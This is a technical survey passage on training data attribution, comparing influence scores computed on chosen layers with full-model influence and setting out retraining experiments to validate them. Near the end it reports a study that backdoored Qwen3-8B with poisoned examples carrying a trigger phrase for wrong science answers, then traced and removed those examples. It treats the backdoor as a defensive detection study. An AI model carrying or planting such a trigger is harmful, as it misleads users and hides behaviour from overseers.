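This experiment used retraining throughout, so it doesn't test influence functions. It shows that even a perfect estimate of the head-only effect can be a poor estimate of the effect of retraining everything. Because it counts images above a threshold, it tests the size of the effects rather than their order. The count could still be 38 if head-only memorisation were much smaller for every image but ranked the images correctly. This difference between size and order may be why the flipped X-rays in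 the background section tended to have higher last-layer scores, although a head-only calculation could badly underestimate their effects.

### A possible explanation from leverage

The head in this experiment does not memorise easily, even though it has more than 200,000 weights, about four for every training image. Least squares suggests a reason, but this is an inference that Feldman and Zhang did not test.

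Fitting the head by least squares, with one output per class, would amount to running 100 separate regressions on the same 2,048 features. An image would therefore have the same leverage (its influence on its own fitted value) in every regression. The average leverage would be at most 2,048/50,000, or about 4%, when training on all the images, and about 6% when training on 70% of them. Adding classes would add weights without raising this limit.

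If an image has leverage h, including it in training changes the output for a class from ŷ₋ to

ŷ = (1 − h)ŷ₋ + hy,

where y is 1 for the class on its label and 0 for the others. Take a mislabelled image for which a head trained without it gives 0.80 to the true class and 0.05 to the class on the label. With a leverage of 0.06, including the image changes these outputs to about 0.75 and 0.11. The head still predicts the true class, so it hasn't memorised the label. That would take a leverage of at least 0.43. A whole network can reach such values because its features can change to fit a single image.

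The heads were classifiers, and the limit is less strict for cross-entropy. Averaged over all the outputs, an image's leverage can't exceed about 4%, but it could be much higher for the image's two or three most probable classes. If this explanation is right, heads should memorise more when there are fewer images per feature, which can be tested. In the dog-versus-fish task from Rubinstein and Hopkins, for example, the head had more features than images and could have fitted every label.

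### The case for the embedding layer

In language models, the first layer is usually a table of word embeddings, which holds a vector of weights for each word or part of a word. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) recommend computing influence on this layer. They use TracIn, which takes the dot product of the training and query gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each product by the learning rate and adds the results. TracIn doesn't use the inverse Hessian.

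Their argument rests on what they call the cancellation effect. Nearly every example uses the final layer and the bias terms, so gradients from different examples pull these weights in opposite directions. Many examples then have large scores, even though the weights hardly move. For a set of weights W, they measure this with the ratio

C(W) = Σ_c η_c Σⱼ ‖∇L(zⱼ, W_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖,

where W_c are the weights at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate. The numerator adds up the sizes of the individual gradients, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved.

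They first tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. For each layer, they deleted the training examples with the highest scores, retrained the network and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. They did the same for the examples scored as most harmful. If the scores are good, the probability should fall after the first deletion and rise after the second.

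| Layers used | Gradient similarity between examples | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

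The last-layer scores were poor, since deleting the examples they marked as harmful made the predictions worse. Embedding scores did about as well as scores from all the layers. These scores exclude the bias terms, which made up only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings. Including the biases almost halved the effect of deleting helpful examples, from −0.065 to −0.036, so it may be worth leaving them out of any dot-product score.

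The deletion results are more convincing than the theory behind them. At a minimum of the training loss, the training examples' gradients add up to zero in every layer, so cancellation is partly a sign that training has converged, which influence functions assume.

Yeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT models on 50,000 comments labelled as toxic or not and on 50,000 news articles. They deleted between 10 and 100 examples at a time and retrained ten times for each deletion. They included influence functions computed on the last layer. Each cell gives two average changes, the first after deleting helpful examples and the second after deleting harmful ones.

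| Score | Toxic comments | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer influence function | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.018 / 0.033 |
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.021 / 0.028 |
| Word overlap | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.090 / 0.072 |
| Embedding TracIn | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.166 / 0.130 |

The word-overlap score replaces the last layer's features with a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It did much better than either last-layer score, which suggests that the last layer had lost information about which texts resemble each other. Using the inverse Hessian didn't help.

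A word's embedding has a non-zero gradient only if the word appears in the text, so embedding TracIn compares only the words that two texts share. It can still do better than word overlap, because those gradients pass back through all the later layers and so depend on context. For the word "not", the gradients were similar in two sentences that used it for ordinary negation, but not when one used it in "not only".

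The advantage was smaller with RoBERTa, a later model in the same family. On toxic comments, the changes were −0.030 and 0.033 for embedding TracIn, against −0.011 and 0.023 for last-layer influence functions. The experiments don't compare influence functions on different layers, because the embedding layer was too large to compute the inverse Hessian. Yeh and colleagues say that their criticism of the last layer may not apply when only that layer is fine-tuned, or when a model generates text instead of choosing a class.

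### The case for middle layers

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (ICLR 2026), Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the cancellation argument and recommend using the middle attention layers. They tested RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples from each.

They flipped 20% of the training labels and fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen attention weights. They then scored every training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and fine-tuned again. They recorded the best test accuracy after this second round and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

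The table gives win rates, the share of comparisons in which one group of layers led to higher accuracy than another on the same dataset with the same seed. The first number in each cell is for DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian separately for each layer. The second is for a single-checkpoint version of TracIn.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
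| Embeddings | – / 0.54 | – / 0.44 | – / 0.40 | – / 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

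The head did badly almost everywhere, which agrees with the earlier study. The advantage of the middle layers is less consistent. With DataInf on RoBERTa, the last quarter of the layers did best, and on the larger models the best layers were often in the first half. The embeddings also did better than the paper's title suggests. With TracIn, at least one version of the embedding score ranked first or tied for first on all four models.

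Removing examples based on some of these scores worked worse than removing them at random. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, Mistral reached 80.8% accuracy after random removal of 30% of the examples. With removal based on DataInf scores, it reached 82.1% using scores from the second quarter of the attention layers, but only 64.7% using scores from the head. On Llama, no method that averaged scores over the validation set did better than random removal.

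Their case against the cancellation ratio is stronger. Across layer groups, the ratio's correlation with accuracy after filtering was only between −0.3 and 0.3. They also prove that adding weights with high cancellation can increase the difference between the scores of a noisy example and a clean one. They prove this only for some validation example, and they acknowledge that the difference can also shrink.

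Vitel and Chhabra ran a second test on Qwen and Mistral, without flipped labels, to check whether the scores linked test problems in grammar and mathematics to training problems of the same type. Early layers did worst, and the best results were generally around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. The best depth therefore depended on the task as well as the model.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for choosing fine-tuning data. For every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, it used that layer's gradients to select training examples, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Middle layers, around layer 15, gave strong results.

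All of these outcomes measure whether a score is useful for a task, not whether it matches full-model influence. A score can be useful for finding flipped labels, because they produce unusual gradients, and still be a poor estimate of how much the model would change without each example. A subset score can also match the full-model score when both are bad for finding noise.

The TracIn results suggest that this happened. Accuracy using all layers was within 0.7 percentage points of accuracy using the head alone on every dataset for Llama, and within 1.1 for Mistral. Both did worse than random removal overall. The most likely explanation is that the head has the largest gradients and dominates the sum over layers, so the two scores removed mostly the same examples. Vitel and Chhabra don't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

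### How averaging over queries changes the result

The low win rates for the head depend heavily on how one combines scores from different validation examples. Averaging gives the most weight to validation examples with large gradients, and a few of these can determine the whole ranking. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting rule, in which each correctly classified validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next, and so on. They then removed the training examples with the most votes first.

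On Mistral, voting raised the win rate of head-only TracIn from 0.27 to 0.75 in a comparison of all methods, and its accuracy on SST-2 from 74.1% to 90.3%. With DataInf, the win rate rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for the head alone and from 0.63 to 0.82 for the second quarter of the attention layers. The middle layers remained ahead, but by much less. Averaging had hidden useful information in the last layer of these models.

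Voting is therefore worth trying before rejecting a layer when scoring data against many queries. But it usually made cosine similarity worse on Mistral, and it reduced accuracy on some datasets for the smaller models. Voting also discards the size of each effect, so it can't improve an estimate of how much the loss would change.

### Keeping every layer of one type

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* computes influence using only the weights in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, at every depth. These make up most of the weights in a typical transformer, and they suit EK-FAC, whose approximation of each layer's curvature was originally designed for MLPs. But this choice misses any effect of a training example on how attention moves information between words.

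On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers. In the upper and lower layers, it was concentrated on training passages with similar wording to the query, while in the middle layers it was concentrated on passages with more abstract connections to the query. Keeping only the final layer would therefore leave out most of the score and bias the results towards passages with similar wording.

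An even spread doesn't determine how well one layer reproduces the total, because that also depends on how similar the layers' scores are. Suppose a model has m layers, their scores have equal variance across training examples, and any two layers have correlation ρ. The correlation between the sum over k layers and the sum over all m is then

√(k(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (m(1 + (k − 1)ρ))).

The table gives this for a model with 40 layers.

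| Correlation between two layers | One layer kept | Four layers kept | Ten layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In practice, scores from some pairs of layers are more correlated than scores from others. Vitel and Chhabra found that scores from early, middle and late layers formed three groups, with strong agreement within each group and weak agreement between groups. Using four neighbouring layers would therefore add little to using just one, so it is better to spread the four across the network.

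This calculation treats full-model influence as the sum of separate layer scores, which is true for EK-FAC because EK-FAC ignores coupling between layers. The even spread also applies only to MLP weights, whereas Vitel and Chhabra got their best results from LoRA matrices on the attention values. They didn't attach LoRA to the MLP layers, so neither study shows whether attention or MLP weights are better.

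### Direct comparisons with the full gradient

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, compared scores from one layer with scores from all parameters, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Each score was the dot product of two examples' gradients, and Schioppa measured the Pearson correlation between the one-layer and full-gradient scores across 4,096 pairs of examples.

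| Layer | Correlation with the full dot product |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.38 |

Schioppa concludes that people should avoid selecting layers. That advice is fair for the embeddings and layer 6, but a correlation of 0.90 from one layer may be enough for choosing examples to inspect. However, the best layer isn't known in advance. The standard GPT-2 reuses the embedding weights in its output layer, so the embeddings' correlation of 0.16 probably applies to both of the usual choices, the first and last layers.

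The scores in this comparison don't use the inverse Hessian, so they correspond to influence functions with very heavy damping. With light damping, flat directions and the coupling between layers could make the correlations higher or lower. Schioppa also compared the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of each layer with those of the full model. Even after the best linear rescaling, the average relative error was at least 19%. This is further evidence that one layer can misrepresent the full model's curvature, but the comparison leaves out the small eigenvalues, which matter most for lightly damped influence.

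Fan and colleagues report the highest correlation in a direct comparison, 0.992, though their approximation also ignores coupling. The scores are sums over parameters, so a layer with very large gradients can dominate them, which may explain the wide range from 0.16 to 0.992.

For dot products, the error from leaving out the body can be bounded without computing the scores. It is at most ‖q₂‖‖g₂‖, the product of the lengths of the two body gradients. If the body has 5% of the squared length of both gradients, the error is at most 5% of ‖q‖‖g‖. That is small compared with an example's dot product with itself, but it can be larger than the dot product of two nearly perpendicular gradients. For lightly damped influence, the bound should use the leftover gradients from the section on leaving layers out instead of the body gradients.

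Schioppa proposes keeping a random projection of the whole gradient instead of choosing layers. With 8,192 numbers per example, the projected dot products had a correlation of 0.98 with the full ones. The projection takes more computation than one layer's gradient because it requires gradients for the whole network, but it avoids guessing which layers carry the influence. It doesn't provide the inverse Hessian, so a high correlation shows only that the dot products match.

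### Choosing individual weights by their variance

A subset can also consist of individual weights from anywhere in the network. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* selects the weights with the largest marginal variances. In a Laplace approximation, a weight's marginal variance is its diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian, up to a constant factor. Fixing a weight at its trained value discards its variance, so the method fixes the weights with the smallest variances. Computing the exact variances requires the full inverse Hessian, so the method estimates them with an approximation that takes less computation.

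Keeping the weights with the largest variance makes sense for estimating uncertainty about the weights, but influence also depends on the gradients. Suppose two uncoupled weights have curvatures of 0.01 and 1, and the damping is 0.1. Their variances are proportional to 1/0.11 and 1/1.1, or about 9.1 and 0.91, so the rule keeps the first. If labels come from the model's own predictions, the average squared gradient of each weight equals its curvature. Their average contributions to self-influence are then 0.01/0.11 and 1/1.1, or about 0.09 and 0.91, so the rule discards the weight that contributes ten times more.

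An extreme case is a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training example. Its incoming weights have zero gradients there, so they have the largest possible variance, 1/δ. The rule would keep them first, although they contribute nothing to any training example's influence. They could still matter for uncertainty, because a new input might activate the unit.

For influence, one could instead rank weights by |qᵢgᵢ|/(Hᵢᵢ + δ), averaged over the relevant queries and training examples. This score uses both the query and training gradients but ignores coupling between weights, so it would need testing. Selecting low-curvature parameters gave worse results in the unlearning experiments by Lyu and colleagues, which supports using more than flatness to choose weights.

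### What speaks for each choice

Using only the final layer is best justified when the body was frozen during training, because the head is then the whole trainable model. This can work even if the head's Hessian is too large to invert directly. On the logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained to recognise digits, an iterative solver was accurate when averaged over ten runs of 5,000 steps, and a single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples. If the body was trained too, the main reasons to use only the final layer are that it needs little computation and may rank suspicious examples well.

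For a text classifier, embedding scores are a good choice for finding examples whose removal would change a particular prediction. They have the best retraining evidence here, and they take little compute because most pairs of texts share few words. For cleaning noisy fine-tuning data, the middle layers of a larger language model are a better first guess than its head, but several depths and both ways of combining queries are worth trying.

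To approximate full-model influence, using a few layers from different depths is safer than using one layer or several neighbouring ones. If a gradient dot product is enough, a random projection of the gradients from all layers is better still. In an image classifier trained end to end, influence computed only on layers near the output cannot be expected to capture what the earlier layers memorised.

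## Validating a subset score

Results from other models can help in choosing which layers to use, but they can't show that a subset score is accurate for a new model. Checking the score's accuracy requires comparing subset and full-model influence on a model small enough to compute both, then comparing each score with a retraining experiment that measures the same quantity. It also requires repeating both comparisons with different damping values and at different checkpoints.

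### Comparing the scores query by query

The small model should match the real one in architecture, length of training and the ratio of head parameters to training examples. Testing two or three sizes helps, because if agreement falls as the model grows, it may be lower still for the real model. The subset and full-parameter scores should use the same query and damping, with an exact inverse or a solver that has converged.

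For each query, three numbers describe how well the scores agree across the training examples:

- The rank correlation compares the whole ordering.
- The sign agreement is the share of examples whose two scores have the same sign.
- The top overlap is the share of the top k examples under one score that are also in the top k under the other.

In a training set of 50,000 images, most images have almost no effect on a given query, so the rank correlation mainly reflects the order of images that nobody will look at. Someone who plans to review fifty images should instead check how many images the two rankings share in their top fifty. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.05 images on average. An overlap of ten is far above chance, but switching to full-model influence would still replace forty of the fifty images. Anyone estimating changes in loss should also fit a line to the two sets of scores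 and check its slope.

These numbers need to be computed separately for each query, because some queries have higher scores than others for nearly every training example. Pooling the queries would turn that difference into a high correlation, even if the two scores disagree about which training examples matter.

### Matching each score to a retraining experiment

| Experiment | What it measures | Score it tests |
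|---|---|---|
| Freeze the body, remove the example and refit the head | The effect on the head alone | Subset influence |
| Retrain everything without the example, keeping the initial parameters and batch order | The effect on this training run | Full-model influence, or subset influence used in its place |
| Retrain everything from new seeds and average the results | The average effect over training runs | Full-model influence, or subset influence used in its place |

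Refitting a small head takes seconds, so one can do it for thousands of examples. If subset influence fails to predict the refit, the problem is in the calculation. For example, the head may not have converged, or the damping may be too heavy. If subset influence predicts the refit but not full retraining, the calculation is accurate, but it measures the effect of removing an example while the other parameters stay fixed, which differs from the effect when the whole model is retrained.

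### A wrong target or a poor approximation

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that people too often blame disagreements between influence scores on approximation error, when the scores can also be estimating different quantities. Three choices define the quantity: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the process that produces the new model. Freezing the body of the network changes that process.

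They tested how much these choices matter on a logistic regression, where they could compute each quantity almost exactly. The model classified FashionMNIST images of clothing and had an L2 penalty of 0.0001. They trained it on 20,000 images until the gradient norm fell below 10⁻¹². They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.408 means about 70% of pairs are in the same order.

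| Quantities compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap of top 5% | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss and change in margin over the next-best class | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.820 |
| Change in loss and change in the true class's logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Removing an example and adding 0.00001 to its weight | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| Removing an example and adding 0.1 to its weight | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 |
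| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |

A logit is the network's output for a class before conversion to a probability. Measuring the logit instead of the loss changes the order of many examples, even though both seem reasonable measures of the model's performance on an image. The last row matters most for choosing layers. A single small gradient step ranks examples roughly as a gradient dot product does, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the inverse-Hessian one. Evidence from dot products that one layer can stand in for the whole network may therefore not apply to influence functions.

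In the third row, the rankings are nearly identical but more than a fifth of the signs differ, so signs need a separate check. A small offset shared by all the examples would explain this, because many effects are close to zero. The offset may come from the penalty, whose weight relative to the data can change slightly when an example is removed.

Li and colleagues then kept the quantity fixed and compared first-order estimates with exact values. The rankings got worse as the gradient step or the added weight grew, except for the logit after one step. That logit is linear in this model's parameters, so its first-order estimate is exact.

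They also repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Removing an example and increasing its weight gave unrelated rankings, with a τ of −0.052 or 0.060 depending on the added weight. The signs agreed for only 5% or 11% of examples, whereas chance would give about half. This is probably because the network had not reached a minimum, so re-optimising it from the trained parameters changed the loss in the same direction whichever example they altered. Adjusting the signs to make removal comparable with added weight would then make them disagree.

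*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also warns that continuing to train a network without one example can measure the effect of the extra steps rather than the effect of the removal. Any experiment that starts from trained parameters therefore needs a control run with the same number of steps and no example removed. Subtracting the control's result leaves the effect of removing the example.

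### Varying the damping and the checkpoint

The comparisons should cover several damping values, for the reasons given earlier. Anyone who uses retraining results to choose the damping should test the chosen value on different queries, since picking the best of several values makes the agreement look better than it is.

Lee and colleagues found that influence can change sign during training, so the choice of checkpoint matters too. They compared the scores at each checkpoint with a retrained network at the same stage. They also varied the settings of the sampling-based influence score and found that agreement with retraining was generally highest with small steps and a strong pull towards the current parameters, which acts like heavy damping.

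These are the likely causes of the main patterns of failure:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Subset influence predicts the head refit but not full retraining | The body's response matters | Include more layers |
| Subset influence doesn't predict the head refit | Unconverged head, high leverage or unsuitable damping | Train the head further, apply the leverage correction or change the damping |
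| The two scores agree, but neither predicts full retraining | Influence functions fail on this network, or the retraining results are too noisy | Add runs before adding layers |
| Full-model influence predicts retraining from the same start but not from new seeds | Too few runs, or an effect specific to one training run | Average over more seeds |
| Subset influence predicts full retraining better than full-model influence does | Poor full-model calculation | Check the solver and the data used for the Hessian |
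| The scores agree only with heavy damping | Both are close to gradient dot products | Limit the conclusion to that damping |
| Agreement varies between checkpoints | Influence changes during training | Use the checkpoint that matches the question |

Adding layers may not help with the third pattern. Bae and colleagues decomposed the disagreement with retraining and showed that most of it can come from sources that affect every layer.

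### Why single removals are hard to detect

The difference between two networks trained on the same data with different seeds is usually much larger than the effect of one example. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of σ between runs. If we train r networks with the example and r without it, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of

√(2σ²/r).

With σ = 0.02, a standard error of 0.0005 requires r = 2 × 0.02²/0.0005² = 3,200 runs per arm, or 6,400 in total. An effect of 0.001 would then be only two standard errors from zero. Testing 50 examples against the same full-data runs would take 51 × 3,200 = 163,200 runs.

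Too few runs can make a perfect score look useless. Suppose the true effects vary across examples with a standard deviation of 0.001. With one run per example, even a perfect score would have an expected correlation of about 0.05 with the measured effects. The expected correlation rises to 0.45 with 100 runs per example and 0.94 with 3,200.

Sharing seeds between the two arms can reduce the number of runs. If the correlation between paired runs is c, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − c, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 3,200 runs per arm to 320. *LoRIF* (2026) used this design for a language model trained on 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models on all but one sequence each, for a total of 2,550 runs. The models for each seed had the same initial parameters and batches, except that the batch with the missing sequence had seven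 sequences instead of eight. *LoRIF* chose the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test wasn't limited to the most influential ones.

Pairing helps only if the two runs stay similar. In a long training run, a small early difference can grow until the final models are almost independent, so it is worth measuring c on about twenty pairs first.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that noise explains much of the apparent failure of influence functions to predict leave-one-out retraining. They treat training as drawing a model from a probability distribution and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. They report that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution after a single removal. But one removal barely changes the distribution, so predicting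 no change would also come close. A useful test has to show that an attribution method is more accurate than this no-change prediction.

This approach also covers effects that an average would miss. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. If a hospital wants to know why retrained models disagree about a scan, the change in variation matters more. A subset score that correctly predicts average effects might still miss changes in variation, so those would need a separate comparison.

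### Removing many examples at once

Removing 50 examples that each change the loss by 0.001 in the same direction should change it by about 0.05. With the same variation between runs, ten runs per arm would give a standard error of about 0.009, small enough to detect the change easily. But adding up individual effects becomes less accurate as the group grows, and the result doesn't show how the examples rank within the group.

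Group removal can also test cases where subset and full-model influence disagree. The model is retrained twice, once without 50 examples that rank near the top only under subset influence, and once without 50 that rank near the top only under full-model influence. If removing the full-model group has a much larger effect, the omitted layers contained information that matters. If the effects are similar, full-model influence may not be worth the extra computation.

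The LDS uses random groups instead. Training noise lowers it, but Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this with as few as two runs per subset. They estimate the noise variance from the difference between runs on the same subset, then subtract the noise's share from the variance of the averaged outputs to correct the correlation. In their tests, the corrected score reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

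Using few subsets also biases a Spearman correlation towards zero. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are roughly normal, the average estimate is about 0.04 too low with ten subsets and 0.005 too low with a hundred. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that combines Spearman's correlation with Kendall's τ. With this correction, 32 subsets estimated the correlation on CIFAR-10 as accurately as 96 subsets without it.

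Two scores can have the same LDS and still disagree, so equal LDS values don't replace a direct comparison of the scores. If subset and full-model influence each have a noise-free Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the retrained outputs, the correlation between their predictions can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the correlation between two sets of predictions over random subsets equals the correlation between the individual scores, so the scores can disagree as much as the predictions do.

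Existing collections of retrained models can save most of the work. Vary and colleagues have released results for 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 runs each, and results for BERT and GPT-2 on 400 subsets with 20 runs each. The data attribution library *dattri* (2024) includes 5,000 leave-one-out models for a logistic regression and 5,000 for a small neural network, all trained on MNIST.

### Differentiating through the training run

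Reference values can also be computed without repeated retraining. If the initial parameters and batch order are fixed, the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact derivative of a query with respect to those weights by working backwards through every training step. This unrolled derivative needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a converged model.

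Chen and colleagues tested unrolled derivatives by removing each of 300 random groups of training data in turn and retraining with the same random choices. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, it was above 0.99 in both cases. These values are high enough to make unrolled derivatives a good reference for both subset and full-model influence.

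Each query takes about as much computation as training the model, but it gives a score for every training example. Twenty backward passes would give twenty complete rankings to compare with a subset score. Chen and colleagues also developed ways to estimate results for many queries using fewer passes than queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, the best estimate had an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for the exact derivatives. Computing a few queries exactly is therefore better for validation.

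The method requires smooth training steps, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that the quantity it carries through training can overflow during a full run. The method's results also apply to only one training run, so a subset score that disagrees with them might still predict the average effect over seeds.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled derivatives converge to influence functions as training continues, apart from a component along directions in which the loss has no curvature. In a regression predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. For a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression on frozen features, the extra component is zero. These results support using full-model influence for a well-trained network and subset influence when only the head is trained, but they don't support leaving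 out layers that were trained with the head.

### What researchers can check in language models

Pretraining a large language model thousands of times is infeasible, but a few runs can test whether influence scores find relevant data. Sindlinger and colleagues ran such a test in the study described earlier by retraining models without the sentences that had a chosen property. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the match between "boy" and "himself", and facts that link two entities, such as a country and its capital.

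They tested K-FAC and two simpler methods on compressed gradients: GradSim, which ignores curvature, and TrackStar, which estimates it from the compressed gradients. For each query, they scored each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on a wrong one, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best method reached 35% in this model and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. A keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse on most of the other tests.

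A sentence without the property may still be ranked correctly. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", and many of the top sentences contained related evidence like this. The study therefore can't show how many of the sentences without the property were wrongly ranked. It also used only one seed per model. Computing last-layer scores for the same models would show whether restricting the calculation to that layer misses relevant sentences.

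*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares three authors with the FashionMNIST study, reached a more negative conclusion. Li, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. On Llama 2, the three gradient-based methods succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, while comparing the model's internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time.

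Random guessing would succeed 8% of the time, so something systematic must have pushed harmless examples to the top. A few examples with very large gradients could have done this. The test shows that these scores were bad at finding harmful data, but not that they mispredict retraining, because it checked only whether examples belonged to the expected category and nobody measured the effect of removing each one.

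The study gives three explanations, and the evidence for them is mixed:

- It argues that the Hessian has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This is true in most directions, but not in the few with curvature, where training gradients lie. The scores with and without the Hessian were indeed very similar, but heavy damping or a solver that stopped early could also cause this.
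- It found that accuracy was unstable as fine-tuning continued, which is a good reason to compare checkpoints.
- It found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the first made the model unsafe. But influence functions also use the direction of the movement, so equal distances don't count against them.

Fine-tuning also makes it practical to remove the top examples and retrain. Li and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to give wrong answers to science questions when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 were poisoned. They ranked the examples by TracIn, using the logit of the answer as the query, then removed the top 10% and retrained. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing the poisoned examples themselves. This is strong evidence that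 the score identified the examples responsible as a group, but it doesn't test the size of each example's effect.

### Why finding mislabelled data is not enough

Experiments by Schioppa and colleagues showed that gradient length alone can reveal many mislabelled examples, so very different scores can find them. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and two scores both rank every mislabelled example above every correctly labelled one. If their orders within each group are unrelated, both scores detect the errors perfectly, but their rank correlation is only 0.27, and neither necessarily predicts the effect of retraining.

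The choice of query can also matter more than the accuracy of the estimate. Li and colleagues computed scores on the last block and head of a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong. Switching the query from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of the inverse-Hessian score from 0.535 to 0.421. Comparing representations, which had worked well for harmful text, was barely better than chance.

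Other detection tasks have the same problem. Dorseuil and colleagues found that last-layer influence identified the training examples most exposed to privacy attacks better than full-network influence did. For one CIFAR-10 model, computing last-layer influence took 30 seconds, while full-network influence took more than two hours. These are good reasons to use the last-layer score for that task, but its better performance also shows that the two scores differed. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), even scores from untrained networks did better than random on one evaluation task. An untrained network contains no information about what the trained one learned, so doing better than random on such a task is little evidence that a score predicts the effect of retraining.
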